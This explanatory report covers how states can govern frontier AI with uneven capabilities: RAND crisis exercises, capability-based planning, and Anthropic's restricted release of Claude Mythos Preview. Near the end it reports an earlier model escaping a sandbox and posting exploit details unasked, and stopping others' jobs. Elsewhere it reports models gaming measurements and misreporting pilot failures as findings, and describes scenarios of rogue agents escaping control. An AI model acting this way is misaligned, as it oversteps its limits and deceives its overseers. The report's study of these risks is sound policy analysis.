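# Whether an AI system that exceeds people in some domains but not others can be managed under national security constraints

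## What uneven capabilities are and what a state can do about them

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can far outdo human experts at one kind of work and fall short of an ordinary professional at another. Suppose a company's model finds security flaws in software better than the best specialists do but fails at tasks that a junior analyst manages, and nobody has tested it on most of the things people might use it for. Officials would have to decide whether the company may release it, whether government agencies may use it, or whether it should stay inside the company. They faced decisions of this kind in 2025 and 2026, and nobody could give them a full list of what the system could do.

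An AI system has uneven capabilities when it performs far above expert level in some domains and below it in others. Writers on AI also call such capabilities "jagged" or "spiky". A capability profile shows a system's performance in each domain instead of giving one overall score. National security constraints are measures a state imposes or requests to protect its security. They include testing before release, limits on access, export licences, secrecy, orders to halt, and containment, which means keeping a model away from systems and networks it should not reach.

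In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organisation RAND, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human programmers. That question is already hard, even though it assumes that the company knows what its model can do and tells the government. The developer of an uneven system may have measured one ability well and hardly examined the rest.

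### Why abilities come out uneven

Capabilities are uneven partly because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The method requires a grade for every attempt, so it works best on tasks a computer can grade. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the right answer, but no such check exists for a policy memo.

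AI developers also have more to gain financially from models that code better than from models that write better. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with some 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, according to *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Writing is also harder to improve because developers have trouble telling whether a new model writes better than the old one. Epoch AI adds that people often discover a model's weak points only by running into them, which makes the next one difficult to predict.

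Breaking into software is about as checkable as a task can be, which is awkward for security. An exploit, a program that uses a flaw to get into a system, either works or doesn't. Training a model on code in general is likely to improve its hacking along with its harmless skills, even if the developer doesn't intend it. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at cyberattack. A perfect score means the test has run out of problems difficult enough for the model, so assessors can't tell from it how much further the ability goes.

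Meanwhile, the weak points have become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of work and found that its gaps no longer consist mainly of simple errors. Mollick asked it to rebuild a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick's checks found no major mistakes. But the first version was dreary and the second was childish, and the model identified neither fault until Mollick pointed it out. Mollick was not sure whether to blame the model's taste or the instructions. An assessor can test for wrong facts with a list of questions, but poor judgment in otherwise correct work is much harder to catch, and an agency that relied on such a model for analysis would have to catch it each time.

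### Danzig's argument against waiting

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton and a member of RAND's board, drew a policy conclusion from this unevenness in a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. He described AI as "spiky", a word he took from Dave Aitel of OpenAI, because it improves quickly in some areas and slowly in others. Danzig argued that there will therefore be no single day on which artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as good as people at most intellectual work) arrives and makes everything else irrelevant. In his view, officials who wait for that day to make decisions will miss the abilities that come earlier. His main example was cybersecurity, where AI automates both attack and defence. Whoever gains these abilities first can repair their own systems before others attack them, or plant exploits in an opponent's,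 an advantage Danzig called "significant but perishable".

He had seen officials wait before. In the 1990s, as Under Secretary of the Navy, he pushed to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every possible biological threat. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg told them that was a fantasy.

Teddy Collins, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy and co-hosted the interview, had more often seen a different failure. Defence and intelligence officials would agree that AI was a very big deal and then name one process that it might speed up by 30% in the next 18 months. Danzig agreed that this was part of the same difficulty. Waiting for a general breakthrough and planning for a modest improvement in everything both leave a state poorly prepared for a system with uneven capabilities.

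The 2026 test results support Danzig's claim about timing. GPT-6 Astra reached the ceiling of a hacking test in the same year that frontier models still fell short of a research group's ordinary standard for its staff. His argument is less useful for deciding what to do once an ability has arrived. Danzig wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but someone who wanted tighter restrictions sooner could start from the same premise.

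### What a single score leaves out

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. An official worried about code would therefore need to watch a different model from one worried about mathematics.

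Other people's indexes have the same problem. GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields including cybersecurity, biology and chip design, ranked the later GPT-6.2 Astra first overall. Yet *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called that model bad at software engineering.

The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is even wider. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the output by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index.

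*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round in October, the leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The score is the share of criteria that a model's work meets, using the criteria by which Epoch would judge a human employee. Only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over, and a model at 65% may have met only the easy criteria. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limits so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a reader in a hurry could easily have believed.

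A selection effect also makes the headline result look worse than it is. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If testers keep removing the tasks that models pass, the models will keep failing the ones that remain. The result is therefore poor evidence that the models are weak, though it is still good evidence that a model can top an index without being ready to take over a research group's ordinary tasks.

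A model with low average ability can still be a security risk. Mollick also told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would need no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. He doubted that it could run the business unaided, but suspected that a few hours of human work a week would be enough to fill the gap. If an attacker can likewise combine a model that does what only a handful of specialists could do before with a moderately competent person who supplies the common sense, the model's failures at junior-analyst work offer no protection.

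### Autonomy, architectural insight and restraint

A list of skills, however long, leaves out three properties that change how dangerous each skill is.

Autonomy is how long and complex a task a system can complete without human help. Evaluators usually express it as the time a skilled person would need for the same task. It matters because it removes the need for a skilled user. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Working on its own, the model started from repairs to the software and worked backwards to the attack. Such repairs reveal where the flaw was, and users who have not yet received the update remain exposed. If the model could only have advised on each step, an attacker would still have needed someone who understood the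 advice.

Autonomy is uneven too. In February 2026 Epoch AI cited measurements in which models that had to work by looking at a screen could complete tasks only a fortieth to a hundredth as long as those in the headline figures. Those abilities were improving quickly, so the numbers have surely changed since. An assessor should therefore measure autonomy separately in each domain that matters.

Architectural insight is an understanding of how AI systems are built and trained that is good enough to improve them, including the system's own successors. Most skills stay roughly where testers found them until the developer trains a new model, but this one can change the capability profile itself. A system that finds a better training method may help its developer raise a weak domain to expert level, which would make earlier assessments out of date sooner than the testers expected. The skill is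 also very valuable to a rival who steals the model, because it helps the rival build the next one.

Measuring how far AI has automated AI research starts with knowing what that research consists of. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in six categories, covering a frontier company's research from end to end, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. It presents the list as a first attempt and invites readers to point out missing tasks. The ratings are its staff's own estimates, so an official can use them to decide where to look, but not for much more.

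Restraint is whether a system stays within its permissions when it is able to exceed them, and no test of skill can reveal it. Fable 5.2 showed restraint on a small scale during Mollick's business experiment. It began setting up scheduled tasks, then asked whether it could take the useful next step of sending public-records requests to local governments. This is one case with little at stake, so it is weak evidence of how a hacking tool would behave on a live network.

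Developers do test for restraint. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke misconduct and found that it caused fewer bad outcomes than any other frontier model in the comparison. It was also more likely to respect limits, both those a user had set and those implied by its surroundings. This ranking can help a customer choose between products, but an official deciding whether to give a model access to a power grid's computers would want to know how often it oversteps and how badly.

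These properties are riskier in combination. A state can tolerate doubtful restraint in a system with low autonomy, because a person sees each step before the next one happens. If the same system works unsupervised for a week, the state relies mostly on the system's restraint to prevent an intrusion. If the system also has architectural insight, a person reviewing its changes to its successor may not understand them well enough to object.

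Officials have no agreed checklist for these three properties. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes one of the more concrete schemes for public bodies facing "jagged" AI. It would have them track autonomy, the use of tools, performance across text and images, reasoning and reliability by domain, but not architectural insight or restraint. It also proposes "if-then" rules, fixed in advance, so that the appearance of a certain ability automatically triggers tighter access, independent review or suspension. This is sensible, and it answers the complaint that governments must otherwise choose between acting too early and waiting too long. But such rules work only for abilities that somebody has measured. Danzig's complaint that senior levels of government had far too little real expertise on AI applies here with some force, because someone has to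 decide which abilities to measure.

### The options, and what "managed" means

States and developers have eight main options while some of a system's abilities are still unknown. A company can take most of them on its own or at a government's request, but some need a government order.

- A developer can hold the model back and keep it off the market, for a time or for good.
- It can limit users, giving access only to people or organisations it has vetted.
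- It can add safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring that stop the model from giving certain kinds of help it could give.
- It can remove a skill in training, for instance by leaving out the material from which the model would learn it.
- It can restrict findings, keeping secret what the model has discovered while people go on using the model.
- It can contain the model by cutting it off from outside systems and networks.
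- It can pause training or testing until it understands a problem.
- A government can license the model, so that its release, its export or access to it depends on a permit.

Whether any of these works depends on what "managed" means, and people use the word for three different aims. The first is preventing people from misusing the system, and the natural measures are vetting users, adding safeguards and removing skills. Safeguards have to withstand people who are actively trying to get round them. Removing a skill is harder to get round, but much of what makes a model good at attacking software also makes it good at repairing software, so defenders lose a useful tool as well.

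The second aim is to prevent the system itself from taking unauthorised actions, which it may do even when the user is honest. Xavier's scheme sorts risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic harm. Unauthorised action fits awkwardly under malfunction, because a system that breaks into a computer it was supposed to leave alone may be performing extremely well. Containment and pauses address this danger. Keeping the model off the market does much less, because the developer's staff continue to run it, often with fewer limits than a customer would have.

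The third aim is to keep the ability from rivals, whether hostile states or their companies. Licences, secrecy and guarding the model against theft all serve this aim, but none of them stops a rival from developing the same ability independently. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download, scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM 5.3, the model that broke into Firefox, is open-weight. A state that keeps a hacking ability to itself can therefore expect about half a year before anyone can download an equally capable model, and a shorter lead if a rival has a stronger model that it has not published.

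## RAND's crisis exercises: what officials do when they do not know what a system can do

A six-month lead leaves little time to develop a policy from scratch. In the testimony about a million programmers, Mitre also urged senators to have plans ready for contingencies such as losing control of a system or a surprise Chinese advance. RAND has been rehearsing such contingencies with officials and analysts. Its researchers expect AGI policy to take shape during crises, when officials have to act on whatever they know. They doubt that the US will deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, because the effects could be so large and are so hard to foresee.

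### How an exercise works

A "Day After" AGI exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation from the players, so RAND can run the same scenario with many groups. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and a facilitator chairs as national security adviser. Each player represents a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate its head.

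In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. The players ask questions, discuss options their staffs have supposedly prepared, and recommend what the president should do. In the second turn, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. The players decide again and then review their first recommendations.

RAND analysts later review the notes from each run for the judgements that determined players' decisions, the abilities players wished the government had, and the plans they wished already existed. Because RAND writes both turns in advance, players' decisions in the first can't change what happens in the second, so the exercise can't show whether those decisions would have worked.

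RAND had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, who works on the programme and describes its aim as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers another 26 games about economic disruption. AI companies have also started planning for "day after" scenarios, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*.

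### Two Moonshots: a claim nobody could check

The scenario closest to the problem of not knowing what a system can do is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. Players first receive intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company asks Washington for direct support. Its system has passed a performance threshold, which the company claims amounts to AGI.

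Each turn of the exercise depended on a technical claim, and players had to judge whether China could keep to its timetable and whether the company had built what it said it had. They wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to have a framework for dealing with the companies. They also wanted a quick way to find out whether reaching AGI first gives a lasting advantage. Without these, they had to rely on their own judgement.

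Their judgements led to opposite policies. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, even though it would bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Players who put safety first were willing to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with Beijing. Better testing would have settled only part of this dispute, because the players also disagreed about which danger mattered more.

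Mitre had suggested in written testimony that nations' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology itself. The runs are consistent with that, since every group got much the same briefing about the technology and the players' recommendations followed their beliefs about it.

Even the players' estimates of how much time they had depended on what each of them meant by AGI. This would be a serious problem with an uneven system. If the company's model programmed better than any human but wrote poor intelligence assessments, one official could call it AGI and another an excellent programming tool, even if they agreed on every test result. Both would learn more from a profile of the model's capabilities than from a yes or no to the company's claim. A lead in finding software flaws might last for months, but a system with insight into model architecture could help the company extend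 its lead with each new model.

When the players debated what was holding AI companies back, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also discussed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would help companies build faster but wouldn't help the government learn what they had built. Sharing classified data with an untested system would also require a lot of trust that the system wouldn't misuse it. A more careful government could support companies only if they gave its testers access to their systems.

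The requests for verification are weak evidence by themselves, because RAND gave the players two claims they couldn't check, which made such requests predictable. It is more informative that experienced people, given the same briefing, then recommended both a race and a truce.

### Robot Insurgency: responses that exclude each other

In Robot Insurgency, the players face a huge cyberattack that has hit vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and the players don't know at first whether an AI system is responsible. A week later, the government learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, for no known reason.

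Smith and colleagues found that players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they suspected a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks, but a government can hardly ask for such close cooperation while mobilising against China.

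Players described some measures as "no-regret" responses because they made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Even these required knowledge the players lacked. In every run they questioned whether the US could carry out a wide shutdown, and they didn't know which systems to unplug first. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too broad to work from in an emergency.

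The players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive responses and towards preventive steps that would themselves do damage. In the second turn, their ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which knock out electronics. If real officials react the same way, they may well do more, and sooner, when they don't know what a system can do.

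Players wanted to capture and study copies of the AI model, trace the agents to an owner, and learn whether the attack was an accident. They doubted that the government could do this quickly. Most AI experts work in private companies, and much of the information would have to come from whoever ran the affected networks. Some players suggested an in-house team, and others suggested a rapid partnership with AI companies. A partnership would be quicker to set up, but it has a weakness if the escaped model belongs to one of the partners.

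These results are not a record of how senior officials behave, because only 17 of the 50 players in the four runs were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and one run had eleven analysts and one official.

### When the lead is in one domain

Other exercises give the AI a dangerous lead in one field. In *Viral Uplift*, AI helps create a new virus, which escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of the exercise with 119 participants. Players argued over whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them altogether, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

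The officials' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is sensible when nobody knows how much the AI contributed, because detecting outbreaks is useful whether the AI's role was large or small. But it does nothing to prevent the next misuse of the model.

RAND's scenarios also include one called Cyber Surprise, and its European branch ran cyber crisis exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members whose government has funded FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals are using for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials cannot reliably assess the model's risks, so they depend on what its developer chooses to tell them. To act against the developer,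 they would have to admit their own failure and damage a company they had promoted as a national asset.

Between two turns of the two-hour game, a competitor releases an open-weight model with equal abilities and few safeguards, ending FlowGPT's short lead. The officials could have pressed one company to limit its users or add safeguards, but such pressure does little once anyone can download an equivalent model.

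The European officials also debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They concluded that governments should agree on the triggers beforehand, much as Xavier proposed with "if-then" rules. They suggested using public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. A government that subsidises a model is in a much better position to demand access when it grants the money than after an attack.

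### What national security practitioners believe

Exercises show how people reason in an invented crisis, while a survey can reach more people without giving them a scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed national security practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports on 111 completed responses from 350 invitations. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

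IST recruited participants through professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so the sample doesn't represent officials in general. More than 93% of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, supported the project.

IST asked respondents what their own community most misunderstood about AI. They most often said that it underestimates the speed of progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others said that it overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others, or that leaders expect too much of current systems and underestimate the difficulty of fitting them into military equipment. One would expect people to misjudge an uneven system in these ways, but the answers are respondents' opinions of colleagues,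 most of whom follow AI less closely than they do. IST did not test anyone's beliefs against what AI systems could do.

Respondents also thought that the government lacked the expertise and independent testing to check what companies told it. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) had likewise recommended a larger pool of government AI experts in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*. The agreement with RAND's exercises is encouraging, but the two sources aren't fully independent because IST drew partly on tabletop exercises when it wrote its questions.

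Respondents had little confidence that anyone could cope if restraints on an AI system failed. IST asked whether operators could detect that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. About 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was set up, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. They answered before OpenAI and others disclosed that summer that their models had broken into real systems.

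The median respondent expected AGI in 2032. IST defined AGI as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, so a system that outdid every human hacker would not count if it was weak in other domains. An official planning around that date could easily miss abilities that matter sooner, as Danzig warned. For a related reason, some respondents didn't think the concept of AGI was a useful basis for policy.

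### Planning without a forecast

If officials can't establish what a system can do, they can still prepare responses that would help in many situations. Defence and emergency planners call this capability-based planning. "Capability" here means something a government can do, such as ordering a data centre to shut down, not an ability of the AI.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, contrast capability-based planning with the usual method of ranking threats by likelihood and impact and preparing for the worst of them. Influenza topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it didn't allow for a virus that spread through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did.

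The method starts with scenarios from four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each class, the scenarios vary by three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, which gives eight combinations. One scenario might involve an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers. Planners would ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally force the cloud company to shut the model down.

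Raters next judge each government capability in each scenario. They decide whether it applies (A), whether the government could deploy it in time, and whether it is necessary, meaning nothing else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness (E) and its harm to others (X) from 1 to 3. A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it applies (A = 1), does some good (E ≥ 2) and avoids the highest level of harm (X ≤ 2). A stricter rule requires E = 3, which counts only capabilities that stop the crisis.

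In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model ranked first, qualifying in 32%. So coordination is nearly always useful but seldom ends a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues don't put much weight on the ranking because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and did the rating themselves.

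Policymakers have shown some interest in this kind of planning. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) described a January 2026 meeting where participants looked for "no regrets" actions and broadly agreed that the dangers don't depend on a single AGI milestone.

The method only partly suits a system with unknown abilities. In Two Moonshots, the government would need testers with access to the company's model and good protection against theft whether or not the company's claim was true, so it could arrange both beforehand. But such preparations would not settle whether the president should race China or negotiate with it. In Robot Insurgency, a government could prepare backup systems and a line to Beijing in advance, but would still have to find out who was attacking before choosing between confrontation and cooperation.

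Uncertainty about what the model can do also affects the ratings. To score containment as effective, a rater has to assume that the model can't get out and hasn't already copied itself elsewhere. Cutting off one data centre might work on the first day of Robot Insurgency and achieve almost nothing a week later. Gaps were especially dangerous in the pilot's loss-of-control scenarios. In some, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. A government that prepared only the most widely useful measures could still fail in those scenarios.

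RAND has proposed varying future runs of Robot Insurgency to learn more from them. Players might get the rapid analysis that earlier groups asked for, or face an attack on better-protected infrastructure. If groups with the analysis agreed on a response and groups without it didn't, that would be decent evidence that the information helps people decide. But the analysis in the exercise would be fictional and always correct, while real testers can be wrong about a model or reach the right answer too late.

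## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back for one ability

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. By the company's account, the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding flaws in software and writing exploits for them. Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that build or run important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

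### What Anthropic knew when it decided

Anthropic's staff had been using the model since 24 February. The *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the announcement, describes how the model found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers. Zero-days are flaws unknown to a program's developers. The model turned many of them into working exploits with very little human guidance.

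Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples of flaws that maintainers had already repaired. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash is useless to an attacker, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

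Some of the standard tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking-competition problems that Anthropic used from the Cybench benchmark, on all ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. In a harder test, the models received 50 kinds of crash from an old version of Firefox and had to build an exploit from them. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one bug, and not reliably, while Mythos Preview exploited four. The testers had left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a user's machine.

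In other fields the model was much less impressive. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts how much it could help someone develop a biological weapon. The median rating was 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. It could summarise weeks' worth of literature in one session, but it recommended complicated methods over simple ones that worked, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and elaborated on a user's bad idea without objecting. In a separate trial, biologists wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 mistakes that would each have ruined the procedure, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6.

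It wasn't a substitute for Anthropic's researchers either. When a user asked it to make a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. One of 18 staff members surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

No rule required Anthropic to hold the model back. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and judged each to be low or very low. It withheld the model because of what it saw the model do to real software, and it states that the decision did not come from the policy. "If-then" rules of the kind Xavier proposed would have worked here only if their drafters had picked this ability in advance and set the threshold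 at about the right level.

### Two ways to measure autonomy

Anthropic had let outside testers, including some from governments, try the model before the announcement. The most detailed public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. UK AISI measures how autonomously a model can hack by the length of the tasks it can complete and by how far it gets through a simulated attack.

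The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a task's length by how long it takes an expert. Testers timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in a hacking suite and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They then ran each model on the whole suite and estimated its time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it should succeed on 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in the suite.

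The institute also fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). In November 2025 the institute estimated *d* at 8 months, or a little under threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The horizons of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster curve. METR, a research non-profit, had found a similar doubling time of about four months for software tasks in general.

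Nobody can say how far above the curve Mythos Preview was, because testers can only locate a horizon where a model starts to fail. The suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being twelve hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. It did this with only 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task, a cap the institute set to keep the results comparable with those of older models. When the testers lifted the cap, they couldn't calculate a horizon at all because success rates were so high.

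A simulated attack, or cyber range, tests whether a model can string many skills together. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. On average, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

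The attempts varied widely around this average. The three complete runs account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. An attacker who can try ten times cares more about the best run than the average, and by that measure the models differed by much more than six steps.

A second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of control systems that run industrial plants. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the test didn't show what it could do to the machinery. The AI Security Institute then received a later checkpoint, a newer version of the same model, which solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. An official who concluded from the April results that industrial plants were safe from this model would have been wrong within weeks,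 even though no new product had been released.

The ranges are easier to attack than most real targets because the attacker starts with access to the network, there are no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it was inside. Its tests can't show whether the model could get through the defences of a bank or a ministry. Anthropic reports that in another outside test, the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

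The results probably overstate how vulnerable real networks are, but they probably also understate what a determined user could get the model to do. The institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, although Mythos Preview was still improving at that point, and a well-funded attacker could use more. The institute is now building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses.

### How the restricted release worked

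In April, Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations, because much of the world's essential software depends on volunteers who couldn't afford the model or the staff to act on its findings.

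Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity, through Anthropic's own service or one of three cloud companies. They didn't need a copy of the model, so Anthropic could keep monitoring their use. Anthropic used automatic classifiers to detect three kinds of activity. The first, prohibited use, was work with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm. The second, high-risk dual use, was exploit development, and the third, ordinary dual use, was searching for flaws.

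The classifiers raised flags but did not block anything in these categories. Anthropic wanted trusted defenders to have the model's full ability, and a defender often has to write an exploit to show that a flaw is real. It kept classifiers that intervened in real time for chemical and biological weapons, but in cybersecurity it relied largely on vetting users instead of safeguards on the model. This is reasonable with fifty organisations but would be much riskier with fifty thousand. Even with fifty, Anthropic could see a partner's employee develop an exploit but couldn't see where the exploit went afterwards.

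Vetting outside users did not prevent problems with the model inside Anthropic. During one test, an earlier version broke out of a sandbox as instructed and then, unasked, posted details of its exploit on several public websites. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it also stopped everyone else's similar jobs. Anthropic thinks the model was recklessly trying to finish its tasks and had no hidden aim, and Anthropic saw nothing as severe from the final version. But it admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff.

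Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project if they met the entry requirements. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the fixed membership with three tiers of access to its newer models, for which security teams can apply, so a one-off decision about a single model became something like a private licensing system.

### The US government as worried authority and user

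Anthropic had been talking to US officials about the model's uses in attack and defence, and it worked with the government for several weeks before the June expansion. Officials had good reason to worry about the model. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports a US official's statement that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised rehearsal of an attack.

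The same result is also a reason to use the model. By July, the US cyber defence agency, CISA, was using Mythos to scan government code for serious flaws, according to unnamed sources cited in The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (2026). Nobody had confirmed how much code the agency had covered.

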